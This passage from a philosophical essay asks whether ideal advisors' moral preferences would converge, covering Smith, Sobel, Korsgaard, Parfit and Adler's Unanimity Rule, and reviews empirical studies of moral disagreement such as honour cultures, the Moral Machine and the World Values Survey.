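Michael Smith rejected this kind of relativism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Hubin's *Converging on values* (1999) describes the aim of Smith's book as reconciling the objectivity of moral statements with their power to motivate, assuming that motivation comes from desires. Smith's solution concerns normative reasons, which justify an action rather than merely explain it. He holds that there is a normative reason to do something in given circumstances only if all fully rational agents would want it done in those circumstances. A fully rational agent has all relevant true beliefs and no false ones, deliberates correctly, is not depressed or otherwise disturbed, and has desires that are as coherent and unified as possible.

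Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, looks back on why he thought this required convergence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever justifies an action must not be arbitrary.
2. Beliefs avoid arbitrariness by answering to the truth, but desires for things as ends in themselves are neither true nor false.
3. Coherence is not enough to make such desires non-arbitrary, because people can have perfectly coherent desires for very different things. Which coherent set a person ends up with may depend on where she started.
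4. Something else must therefore do for desires what truth does for beliefs. Smith proposed that a desire is non-arbitrary if everyone who reasoned flawlessly would share it.

Suppose Cora discovers that she wants the shrine only because her grandmother took her to one every week, and that an equally rational Cora with a different grandmother would have wanted a farm. Smith thinks this should make her doubt that she has any reason to build it. But if all rational agents would want a shrine, her upbringing only helped her see a reason she could have recognized with any upbringing.

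Smith still had to show that rational agents would converge. He accepted that if information and coherent reasoning could not lead people to the same desires, his account would entail that there are no moral facts.

### Tastes and ideals

Matters of taste are the clearest counterexamples, since nobody expects perfect rationality to make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith replied that a person's tastes are part of their circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar. Rational agents could therefore have different tastes and still agree about what each person should do given that person's circumstances, including their tastes.

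Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, accepts this reply but shows how much agreement Smith would still need. He uses Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat it in any situation where he likes it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants himself not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Two people who agree about what to do in every possible situation must therefore share the same ideals and agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes.

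Among the heirs, Smith's reply may help with Ana but not with Cora. If Ana wants the farm because she enjoys farming, she can accept that she would have reason to choose the wood if she enjoyed walking among trees instead. Cora thinks she would owe the dead a shrine even if she stopped caring about them. Unless reflection leads Ana to accept this or Cora to give it up, they will disagree about what someone in Cora's position should do.

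Sobel adds that many ideals are not moral. Someone may want to dress fashionably in the future even if she no longer cares about fashion by then, without thinking that people who dress badly are immoral or irrational. Gibbard calls such ideals existential, because they are choices about what kind of person to be. Full convergence would require them to disappear or turn out to be demands of reason. A defender of moral convergence could give up this part of Smith's claim and say that rational agents would agree only about right and wrong. This narrower claim is more plausible, but it leaves out many of the preferences that an aggregator has to deal with.

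Smith's convergence also concerns what each person wants from her own point of view. If you and I each want the larger slice of cake for ourselves, our desires have the same content in this sense, although only one of us can have the slice. People could therefore agree in this sense and still rank outcomes differently.

### Are unshared desires arbitrary?

Sobel also rejects the claim that reasons need convergence. If Smith means that nobody can take her desires seriously once she sees that she might have had others, he is mistaken about psychology, since plenty of philosophers believe that their reasons depend on such desires and still act on them. If he means that she would not be justified in taking them seriously, he assumes what he needs to prove. Sobel could rationally have lacked his preference for chocolate ice cream, but it still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. He sees nothing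 incoherent in the idea that all reasons are like this.

Smith also argued that without convergence, people discussing reasons would talk past each other, because Cora would be talking about reasons-for-Cora and Ana about reasons-for-Ana. Sobel replies that they could both be discussing Cora's reasons. What Cora would want after proper deliberation is a fact about Cora, and Ana can be right or wrong about it, just as she can be right or wrong about how red wine affects Cora's health. Accepting this view may mean giving up the idea of reasons that apply to every rational agent as such, which is the kind that an objective morality seems to need.

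Smith later defended convergence by arguing that it is part of what "rational justification" means. He argued in 1997 that a justified desire is one whose justification other people could also see. Adler reconstructs the argument by imagining two advisors who know all the same facts, including each other's preferences. If they still disagree, neither can think that the other could see her preference as justified, since the other has reasoned just as well and reached a different conclusion.

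This works only if a justification may not refer to the person who gives it. One advisor might prefer Renaissance painting because it fits the aesthetic values she has had since childhood, and another might prefer modern painting for the same kind of reason. Each can understand the other's justification without changing her mind. Impartiality does not obviously exclude such justifications either. Adler's example is Sarah, who sets aside her own position in society and prefers much higher taxes because equality fits her deepest values. He concludes that a theorist can reasonably accept or deny that rationality forces convergence. So agents who are rational by Smith's definition do converge, but whether anyone could meet that definition remains as uncertain as before.

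Bernard Williams gave the best-known account on which reasons depend on a person's existing motivations. In "Internal and External Reasons" he argued that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from desires, loyalties and commitments she already has. On this view, a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol he has mistaken for gin. Williams also discusses Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he join the army. Their insistence gives him no reason to join if he hates everything about military life and no amount of good deliberation would change that.

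Williams understood deliberation broadly, to include imagining what an option would be like and working out what would make for an entertaining evening if one wants entertainment. Smith mostly agreed, so the two disagreed mainly about where deliberation leads. Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that Williams's condition does not settle this. There could be conclusions that every rational person would reach whatever her starting motivations, although his account gives us no reason to expect them.

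### Coherent eccentrics

Critics of convergence often describe people who seem to make no mistake but want terrible or bizarre things. Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, who aims only to make others suffer as much as possible. He knows exactly how his victims feel, and his desires are consistent with each other. If such a person is possible, full information and coherence do not guarantee even minimal concern for others.

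Parfit imagines a man with Future Tuesday Indifference, who cares about his future pains as everyone does, except those that will occur on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild discomfort on any other day, although he knows the agony will hurt just as much as it would on another day. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational, even though it involved no factual error.

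Sharon Street defended the coherence of such characters in 2009. She argues that they seem irrational partly because we picture ordinary people with one strange desire added. A human being described as wanting only to cause suffering would almost certainly have other desires that conflicted with this one. A really coherent character would have a very different psychology, and Street thinks it is much easier to accept that such a creature has different reasons. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, reports her point that if the man's indifference to pain on a future Tuesday ends at midnight, when that Tuesday begins, his earlier and later selves would in effect be at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. The reply argues for a different interpretation of the case, so even the man's psychology is disputed.

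Street's argument weakens the intuition that these characters must be irrational, but it does not prove that they are possible, because we can sometimes conceive of things that are impossible. For example, we can conceive of a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, but if the conjecture is true, a counterexample is impossible. Smith could likewise say that a perfectly rational Caligula seems possible only because we do not fully understand what rationality requires. However, mathematicians know what a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would have to establish, whereas nobody has identified an error that Caligula must be making without first assuming that rational people care about others.

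The eccentrics are also stronger evidence about rational agents in general than about humans. Humans have similar brains and needs, so idealised humans might agree even if idealised agents of every kind would not. Adler notes that a theorist could restrict the advisors to humans and try to show empirically that they would agree. Convergence would then be a fact about our species rather than a requirement of reason, but that could be enough for an aggregator concerned only with humans.

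### Can agency supply common ends?

Korsgaard tries to derive common ends from what it is to be an agent. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need a conception of themselves, such as being a parent or a farmer, under which they value their lives. But these identities matter to them only because, as reflective creatures, they need reasons to act. She concludes that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, meaning their capacity to choose ends through reflection. She then argues that reasons are public by nature, as the meanings of words are, so my humanity cannot give me reasons without also giving you reasons.

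If this argument works, Caligula is incoherent after all, because he treats his own capacity for choice as valuable while he torments others who have it. Gibbard introduced Caligula in reply to Korsgaard, and the example casts doubt on the argument's last step. Caligula can value his own power of choice as a mother values her own child, without thinking that everyone else's has the same claim on him. He can understand his victims' reasons to escape without counting those as reasons for him to let them go. Korsgaard's comparison with language explains how people can understand each other's reasons, but they can do so without sharing them.

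David Enoch raised a different objection in 2006. He argued that even if agency commits everyone to certain ends, a person could still ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who is very similar but lacks those commitments. Defenders reply that nobody can ask for a reason, or act on the answer, without already being an agent. This may show that agency is inescapable, but it doesn't show that the kind of agency we cannot escape includes concern for others.

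Smith has since moved in a similar direction. He still accepts much of *The Moral Problem* but now thinks its route to his theory of value "leads to a dead end". He starts instead from the nature of agents, whom he describes as parts of a causally ordered world who can know what it is like and satisfy their desires in it. He argues that we could not know we exist unless we were agents of this kind, and that all reflective agents are subject to deontological requirements, which restrict how they may pursue good results.

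Korsgaard's and Smith's arguments could rule out Caligula without settling the heirs' dispute. None of the three proposed uses of the land need disrespect anyone's humanity or interfere with anyone's ability to know the world and act in it. Agents might have to agree on how to treat one another but could still disagree about whether a farm is better than a shrine.

### Parfit's mountain

Parfit hoped for another kind of convergence. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles, and he compared the three schools to people "climbing the same mountain on different sides". On his version of Kantianism, everyone should follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose. Rule consequentialists favour the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. Contractualists in Scanlon's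 tradition favour principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit claimed that the principles that would make things go best are the only ones everyone could rationally choose, and that nobody could reasonably reject them.

This would be an important result, because philosophers have often cited the conflict between these theories as evidence that moral disagreement is permanent. But Parfit's argument depends on his view that everyone has strong reasons to care about what is impartially best, whatever they want. Williams and Street deny this, so they can reject the step that unites the theories. Susan Wolf, in a commentary published with the book, also doubted that the traditions needed to merge, since each may express something valuable that the others leave out. The combined theory is also about which acts are wrong, so if it permitted all three uses of the land, the heirs could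 all accept it and still rank the uses as they do now.

Parfit also predicted that in ideal conditions, with full knowledge of the non-moral facts and no distorting influences, people would have similar moral beliefs. As a moral realist, he saw such agreement as a sign that people had found the truth, not as what made it true. He admitted that deep disagreement in those conditions would count against his view. Nobody can test this prediction directly, but evidence about actual moral disagreement bears on it.

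### What if the advisors disagree?

Smith's critics have not proved that ideal advisors would disagree, but Smith has not proved that they would agree. Adler therefore asks what the moral facts would be if they did not. He lets the advisors' rankings and the moral ranking have gaps, but requires all of them to be transitive. He then considers a rule that turns the advisors' rankings into a moral ranking and satisfies five axioms. Three are familiar from Arrow: universal domain (the rule must handle every combination of rankings, here including rankings with gaps), weak Pareto (what every advisor strictly prefers is morally better) and independence (only the advisors' preferences between x and y affect how x and y rank). The other two are:

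- **Intermediate Pareto:** if every advisor either strictly prefers x to y or is indifferent between them, then x is morally at least as good as y.
- **Anonymity:** if the advisors swap rankings among themselves, the result stays the same.

The two Pareto axioms express the theory's central idea, which is that the advisors cannot all be wrong together if their preferences make up the moral facts. Anonymity has a similar basis. It would make sense to give better judges more weight if the preferences were only evidence about independent moral facts, but on this theory there are no such facts.

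Adler proved that with more than two options, only one rule satisfies all five axioms, which he calls the Unanimity Rule. It counts x as at least as good as y exactly when every advisor strictly prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. The rule leaves the pair unranked if one advisor strictly prefers x and another strictly prefers y, or if any advisor cannot compare the two.

Three advisors whose rankings have no ties or gaps are enough to show why. The first step is to show that the rule must treat every pair of options alike. Suppose all the advisors were indifferent between the wood and the shrine. Intermediate Pareto would make these two equally good, so the farm would have to compare the same way with both. By independence, whenever the advisors divide over farm and wood as they do over farm and shrine, the rule must give the same result for both pairs. Repeating this step extends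 the result to every pair.

Now suppose two advisors prefer one option and the third prefers the other. By anonymity, it does not matter which advisor is in the minority. The rule could do four things:

1. It could side with the majority. But the heirs' rankings would then lead round in a circle, as in their vote, which violates transitivity.
2. It could side with the minority. The heirs' rankings would then produce the same circle in reverse.
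3. It could declare a tie. Suppose Ana ranks the wood first, the farm second and the shrine third, while Ben and Cora both rank the farm first, the shrine second and the wood third. The farm would tie with the wood and the wood with the shrine, so by transitivity the farm would tie with the shrine. But all three advisors prefer the farm to the shrine, so weak Pareto ranks it higher.
4. It could leave the pair unranked, which is the only possibility left.

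If the heirs' original rankings are their idealised moral preferences, the rule doesn't rank any of the three uses above another, because the heirs disagree about every pair. It does rank the quarry below all three, because nobody prefers the quarry to any of them and each use has at least one advisor who strictly prefers it to the quarry. Of the 216 possible profiles without ties, the rule gives a complete ranking in only 6 and ranks nothing in 102.

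Adler's theorem also answers Smith's claim that there would be no moral facts without convergence. The Unanimity Rule yields moral facts wherever no advisor dissents, even if advisors disagree about many other things. While Smith tried to establish agreement through a demanding theory of rationality, Adler assumes that any disagreement is possible and still finds that one option can be better than another only if no advisor prefers the reverse.

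### Partial agreement and a third option

Universal domain is a strong assumption, and anyone who shares Smith's view of rationality will reject it. Adler himself thinks its plausibility depends on the options. If three options differ only in how many babies are tortured (none, ten or 100,000), it is hard to believe that any ideal advisor would prefer more torture. If one option causes non-fatal injuries, another a serious loss of liberty and a third pain and suffering, it is easier to believe that advisors could rank them in any order.

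Where only some combinations of rankings are possible, other rules can satisfy the remaining axioms. Majority voting works, for instance, if the number of advisors is odd and their preferences are always single-peaked. But Adler adds the condition that the same pattern of rankings must give the same pattern of moral facts whatever the options are, because only the advisors' preferences are supposed to determine what is morally better. If for each size there is some set of options that allows every pattern of rankings, this condition extends the Unanimity Rule to every choice among three or more options. A theorist who wanted majority voting for questions about taxation and unanimity for questions about liberty would have to explain the difference by something other than the advisors' preferences.

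Adler argues that a rule should cover preferences the advisors do not actually have because, if moral facts arise from preferences, the rule resembles a law of nature. The law that salt dissolves in water applies even to salt that nobody ever puts in water, and a moral law should similarly cover what would be better if the advisors had different preferences. This is a good argument for someone who wants to explain moral facts, but it is less relevant to an aggregator who only has to make one decision for three particular people.

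Independence is the easiest axiom to question. Adler defends it with the example of a government choosing between a policy that makes people happier and one that gives them more freedom. It would be odd if the moral ranking of these policies depended on whether the government was also considering a public health programme. But he accepts that a theorist might give up independence because of its consequences. Someone confident that there are moral facts even where ideal advisors disagree could conclude that the Unanimity Rule leaves too much unranked and that one of the axioms behind it must be false. Giving up independence would allow the Borda count, though it gives the heirs only a three-way tie.

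A more radical change would be to use the strength of the advisors' moral preferences. Adler doubts that there is any such strength to measure. He thinks it makes sense to say that curing Ron's headaches would improve his life more than a larger television would, but strange to say that Ron should give to Oxfam because this would raise his "moral satisfaction" more than giving to Greenpeace. Adler also thinks that ordinary moral talk is about better and worse, not degrees of goodness. This seems to overlook how often people say that one wrong is much worse than another. Even so, comparing how much worse Ana thinks the shrine is with how much worse Cora thinks the wood is would raise the problem of interpersonal comparison again, now for convictions instead of interests.

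### Which version of Cora?

All of this assumes that each advisor has one set of idealised preferences. Carlsmith argues that there may be no such set, because different ways of idealising the same person could give her different values. Perhaps Cora would keep her belief about the dead if she studied theology before biology, but lose it if she studied biology first. Both versions of her would have read the same books by the end, so we could not use "full information" to decide which one speaks for the actual Cora.

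It is also unclear which changes count as improvements. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who has not read it may regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had improved her understanding. If moral facts existed independently of our preferences, we could ask which judgment was closer to the truth. An ideal-advisor theorist cannot appeal to such facts, because idealised preferences are supposed to determine what the moral facts are.

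The difficulty remains if the person chooses her own procedure. Cora may be undecided about how she wants to reflect, or may favour a method that would prevent her from discovering her mistakes. If we ask instead which procedure she would choose after idealisation, we first need a procedure for idealising her. Many procedures would also lead people to endorse them, as someone brainwashed into valuing paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

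In 1994, Sobel raised a related problem that crazy88 and a co-author call "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over her life, so her idealised self at thirty may give different advice from her idealised self at sixty. Sobel also argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. An ideal advisor might therefore have to live each life in turn, forgetting it before the next, and then recover all the memories at once. Sobel doubted that the advisor could then judge each life fairly, or even stay sane.

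The article's proposed solution is a parliament of one person's idealised selves, who vote and trade with each other. It comes from a discussion of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for basing an AI system's goals on idealised human preferences. The parliament is meant to help such a system estimate what someone values, not to define value, so a rough answer may be enough. For an ideal-advisor theorist, however, the aggregation problem now arises within a single person, because somebody has to decide which selves get seats and how they vote. Suppose one version of Cora ranked the uses of the land as Ana does, and another ranked them as Ben does. Together with the version that still wanted the shrine, they would reproduce the heirs' circle.

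Carlsmith allows that idealised selves may agree about a great deal even if they do not fully converge. He thinks that torturing cats would be a mistake for him because no plausible version of himself would favour it, even if those versions differed on other things. Cora's idealised selves might likewise all reject the quarry but disagree about the shrine. She would then have to decide which of them to listen to, and Carlsmith regards that decision as partly creating her values and partly discovering them.

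## What does the evidence on moral disagreement show?

Researchers can question only actual people, who are partly informed and partly biased, rather than an idealised Cora. They then have to try to work out which disagreements, like the one about the shrine, would remain if people's ignorance and bias were corrected. Both sides of the debate about convergence accept that people disagree about abortion, euthanasia, capital punishment and eating meat, but they dispute what causes these disagreements.

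### Why disagreement alone proves little

Suppose two people disagree about the death penalty because one believes it deters murder and the other does not. Better evidence about deterrence might settle the matter, so their disagreement is not evidence that their values conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists several other explanations of this kind. Self-interest can make people resist a view that condemns what they want to do. Prejudice, lack of imagination and a failure to think systematically can also prevent agreement. Some disagreements may be only apparent. If one society accepts polygamy and another rejects it, each may be judging what suits its own circumstances, and both judgements could follow from the same basic principles.

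The entry calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist even in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for. Sceptics about aggregation need evidence of radical disagreement, because only this kind of disagreement supports the claim that ethical conflict is irreducible.

In the mid-twentieth century, Richard Brandt looked among the Hopi of the American Southwest for moral disagreement that did not come from different factual beliefs. Hopi children sometimes tied captured birds to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and an informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt asked whether the Hopi thought that animals feel no pain, or that an afterlife would reward the birds for their suffering. They believed neither. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a basic difference in attitude towards animals.

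The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, which describes the study, also reports an objection by the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams. She argues that practices have meanings specific to their culture, so an outsider can never be certain that two groups are judging the same thing. But if this uncertainty makes evidence of disagreement worthless, it makes evidence of agreement worthless too. A more modest worry is that Brandt could rule out only the explanations he thought of.

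### Insults in the American North and South

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that research on honour cultures provides a better example of radical disagreement. In an honour culture, a man who lets an insult pass loses his reputation for strength, so he must make the offender retract it or punish him. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen claimed in 1996 that such a culture persists among white people in the American South. They traced it to settlers from herding regions of Britain, where animals were easy to steal and the state did little to stop thieves, so a herder benefited from a reputation for violent revenge.

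Nisbett and Cohen had several kinds of evidence. In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts. In a field study, they sent hundreds of employers a letter from an invented job applicant, a hardworking man of 27 with one conviction. In one version he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight. In the other he had stolen a vehicle when his family needed money. In the 112 replies they assessed, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but the two groups responded alike to the thief.

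In a laboratory study, white male students at the University of Michigan from the northern and southern United States walked down a corridor, where an actor bumped into them and swore at them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more than twice as much in the insulted southerners as in the insulted northerners. Testosterone showed a similar difference.

Doris and his colleagues then considered the usual ways of explaining a disagreement away. They argued that southerners were not making special exceptions for themselves, since the employers sympathised with a stranger. The two regions also did not seem to disagree about the facts, because everyone could see that the applicant had suffered an insult. And nobody had independent evidence that southerners reasoned worse. Perhaps southerners would change their minds if they vividly understood how much violence their code causes, but they might also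 think honour worth the violence. Doris and his co-authors hold that anyone who predicts a change of mind has to argue for that prediction.

Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser replied that the data show only a difference in how strongly people disapprove of violence. Brian Leiter suggested that southerners might just be more willing to forgive it. The employers' letters could be read this way, since one can pity a man who killed someone without thinking he was right to fight. The hormone results are even weaker evidence of moral judgement, because they measure how angry or stressed the students became. The surveys are the best evidence, because people had to say what they thought was justified.

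Differences in how strongly people hold the same values would still matter when aggregating their preferences. Two people may both dislike violence and humiliation, but if one minds violence more and the other minds humiliation more, they will rank "fight" and "walk away" in opposite orders.

A more serious objection is that the people in these studies had not reflected much. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, points to evidence that most moral judgements are quick intuitions, which people often cannot explain. Many moral realists think that proper moral inquiry requires reflective equilibrium, a slower process in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. Surveys of immediate reactions do not show what disagreement would remain after that process. Fitzpatrick claims only that Doris and his colleagues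 have more work to do, not that the disagreement would disappear. That seems fair, but the realist's prediction of agreement is equally untested.

*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?*, another critique, accepts the disagreement but argues for pluralism, the view that there are several genuine sets of moral values. It rejects the theory that honour exists to deter thieves and treats honour as a system for regulating contests over prestige. On this account, honour norms differ from liberal ones even more deeply than Nisbett and Cohen supposed, but they remain attractive in certain contexts, which the article takes as support for pluralism. A pluralist can be a realist and still agree with the sceptic that honour and liberal restraint will sometimes conflict.

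### Accidents, omissions and an innocent man

Fraser and Hauser thought that a study of Mayan villagers in the Mexican state of Chiapas offered clearer evidence. Western internet users and Mayan people in a nearby town judged it substantially worse to cause a harm by acting than to let the same harm happen. The villagers saw no such difference. The groups disagreed about whether the distinction matters at all, so it is hard to explain the result as one group feeling the same disapproval more strongly.

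Intention seems even more basic to morality than the difference between acts and omissions. In *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) used one standard method in ten societies to measure how far a wrongdoer's intentions affected people's judgements of his actions. Eight of the societies were small-scale, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers, and two were Western, one urban and one rural. Intentions had a large effect in both Western societies and little or none in some of the others. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that every society took some account of intentions, motives and circumstances, so the societies apparently differed in how much these mattered and in which cases.

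Barrett and colleagues suggest that the Western pattern may reflect norms that evolved fairly recently in large industrial societies, rather than something built into human moral judgement. Their result is evidence against treating Western intuitions as universal. It is weaker evidence of irreducible conflict, because people in different societies may have different factual reasons for ignoring intentions. Where everyone drinks from one well, for example, villagers might condemn someone who accidentally polluted it as harshly as someone who did it on purpose, because carelessness there endangers everyone. A Western visitor who came to depend on the well might agree.

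One unpublished study did check people's factual beliefs. Fitzpatrick reports that Kaiping Peng, working with Doris and others, gave Chinese students and American students of European descent a story about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. The authorities do not know who the murderer is, but a riot will kill many people unless they punish someone at once, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say that this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups gave similar answers about whether the man would suffer and whether a riot would cause suffering.

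Fitzpatrick notes that the Chinese students still blamed somebody for the innocent man's fate. He infers that both groups valued individual liberty and social harmony but disagreed about how to trade one for the other. He thinks this is arguably less troubling for a moral realist than disagreement about the values themselves. Some realists go further and say that people who share values do not have the kind of disagreement that threatens realism, but *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) rejects this reply. Even if the reply succeeds in defending realism, it does not help anyone aggregate the students' preferences, because the authorities must either frame the man or not, and the two groups rank those options differently.

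### Seven values in sixty societies

The best evidence of common ground comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019). Its theory is that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting others' property.

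To test this, they used an archive of anthropologists' writings and a sample of 60 societies chosen to represent the world's regions. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from 603 sources, and coders recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. In 961 of the 962 resulting observations, the behaviour was considered good. The exception concerned the Chuuk people of Micronesia, who, according to one anthropologist, admired open theft because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

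No society in the sample condemned any of the seven, which is strong evidence against the idea that moral codes can vary without limit. But the anthropologists did not record every behaviour everywhere:

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping kin | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
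| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

Curry and his co-authors reasonably attribute many of the gaps to thin records, since they found more of the values in societies whose records had more paragraphs. The figure for dividing resources is also low partly because their definition excluded general praise for sharing.

The categories are broad enough to hide serious disagreements. The coders counted both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises as "reciprocity". A society that favours revenge and one that favours forgiveness would therefore both count as approving of reciprocity, although Nisbett and Cohen studied exactly this kind of difference. Likewise, a society could count as respecting property regardless of whether women could own land or chiefs could own slaves.

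The study measured whether societies share values. Curry and colleagues say they could not measure how strongly people held each value or how they resolved conflicts between values, but their impression was that societies ranked the values differently. Some put family before group and others put group before family, and some demanded revenge where others put group solidarity first. Their theory predicts this, because societies that face different problems of cooperation should prioritize different solutions.

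The psychologist Paul Bloom added, in a comment published with the article, that people moralise much besides cooperation, including sex and the treatment of the dead. He doubts that any culture is indifferent to what happens to a loved one's corpse. If he is right, Cora's conviction reflects a nearly universal concern. But Ana could share that concern and think a gravestone is enough. All three heirs could endorse every value on Curry's list and still rank the farm, the wood and the shrine as they do.

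### Evidence about priorities

Rankings do not always vary. In a supplement, Curry and colleagues summarise an earlier study that asked people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia to rate the seriousness of antisocial offences. People in all six countries broadly agreed on how the offences ranked and how much punishment they deserved. This is stronger agreement than a shared list, though most of us would expect robbery and minor theft to be easier to rank than loyalty and justice.

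To study moral priorities directly, Edmond Awad and colleagues built the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and made them choose whom it would kill. In 2018 they reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They varied who was in the car and on the road to estimate how much features such as age and sex affected people's choices. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

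These preferences varied in strength, however. Countries fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included many Asian countries, than in the Southern one, which included much of Latin America. A weaker average preference can reverse a decision when two considerations conflict, for example if the car must hit either two old people or one child.

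The visitors were volunteers with internet access, and young men were overrepresented, so the results do not describe whole populations. The format also prevented people from expressing some moral views. For example, someone who agreed with Taurek that each person should have an equal chance could not choose a coin toss. Because the estimates are averages, a country in which everyone slightly favours the young could have the same estimate as one that is sharply divided.

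The World Values Survey has put the same questions to representative samples since 1981, so it can show whether countries' priorities are moving closer together. Seventy-six countries have taken part more than once, with over 400,000 respondents in total. Countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 values questions that appeared in every round. The largest changes concern tolerance and obedience, and the gap has grown mainly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. In Australia's first survey, 39 per cent of respondents chose obedience as an especially important quality in children, compared with 32 per cent in Pakistan. In the latest figures, the share was 18 per cent in Australia and 49 per cent in Pakistan. Neighbouring countries, however, have become more alike in their values.

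The question about children measures priorities, because respondents may choose only a few qualities from a list. A Pakistani parent who picks obedience may value independence too. Other questions measure approval by asking whether something such as divorce is justifiable. Answers to both kinds of question show no common outlook after four decades of trade, travel and mass communication. But the survey did not ask people to correct their errors, so neither the growing gap it found nor a shrinking one could settle whether ideal convergence would occur. If the whole world adopted Western values because Western films were popular, it would still be an open question whether anyone had good reason to adopt them.

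### What reflection changes

Leiter thinks disagreements among professional philosophers are the best evidence against convergence, because philosophers have had training, time and access to each other's arguments. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of about 1,800 philosophers, 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32 per cent towards deontology (which puts duties and constraints first) and 31 per cent towards consequentialism (which judges acts by their results). Respondents could choose more than one. Philosophers have not yet converged on a single moral theory, though careful reflection might still lead them to one.

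They agree more about cases. About 63 per cent would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and 13 per cent would not. But only 22 per cent would push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although the same number would die. This fits Parfit's hope that rival theories support many of the same verdicts, but a substantial minority still dissents from each verdict after studying the arguments.

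Parfit thought it was too early to give up on moral agreement, since religion had constrained moral inquiry for most of history and people had practised secular ethics for only a short time. Philosophers may also be a poor sample of ideal inquirers, because they build careers on defending positions and those who answered the survey mostly work in a few academic traditions. Their disagreement is therefore good evidence that academic reflection does not bring convergence, but weaker evidence about reflection without those pressures.

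Deliberative polls measure how ordinary people's views change when they learn about issues and discuss them together. The organisers survey a representative sample, give the participants balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In 2019 a poll called America in One Room brought about 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply to live there legally fell from about 80 per cent to about 40 per cent.

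This gives some support to the view that ignorance and hostility cause much political disagreement. But the participants were judging policies, and they may have changed their minds because they learned what the policies would do, or out of politeness towards people they had come to like. Deliberation of this kind seems to remove a good deal of reducible conflict, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining conflict is irreducible.

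### Do people share instincts behind their values?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks that even differences that look fundamental often come from something people share. In Slate Star Codex's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, he describes values as rules of thumb for problems too hard to work out explicitly, and suggests that these rules can harden in stages. One of his examples is punishment, which starts with the practical problem of deterring antisocial behaviour. Evolution and culture make people angry at wrongdoers, which helps to solve it. People then explain the anger by supposing that crimes put the world out of balance. Finally, some come to believe that wrongdoers should suffer even if this prevents no further crimes.

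On this view, people with different values have stopped at different stages. Someone who condemns promiscuity and someone who asks only about disease may both feel some disgust, which once protected people from infections they did not understand. The first has turned that disgust into an ideal of purity, while the second has replaced it with medical knowledge. Alexander admits that he would hesitate to touch HIV-infected blood even if he knew it was safe, so he can understand the other side's values as stronger versions of his own instincts.

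Cora's shrine would fit this account well. Honouring the dead may help hold families together and encourage people to keep promises to the dying. If Cora values the shrine only for these effects, the heirs could look for another way to achieve them, and their conflict might turn out to be about means.

The best reply comes from Alexander himself, who imagines a defender of retribution pointing out that a love of wild landscapes also began as a rule of thumb for finding food and water. Few people would pave over Yellowstone because they can now get food more easily. The same goes for wanting to relieve suffering, which may have evolved because helpful people gained allies. If an obsolete origin discredited a value, it would discredit utilitarianism as much as retribution. Cora can therefore accept the whole story about families and promises and still want the shrine for its own sake.

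Alexander offers examples rather than data, but his account of where many values come from is plausible. It is a reason to look for a shared purpose before calling a conflict irreducible. But it does not show that people would return to that purpose on reflection, and his own reply suggests that many would not.

### What a decisive test would need

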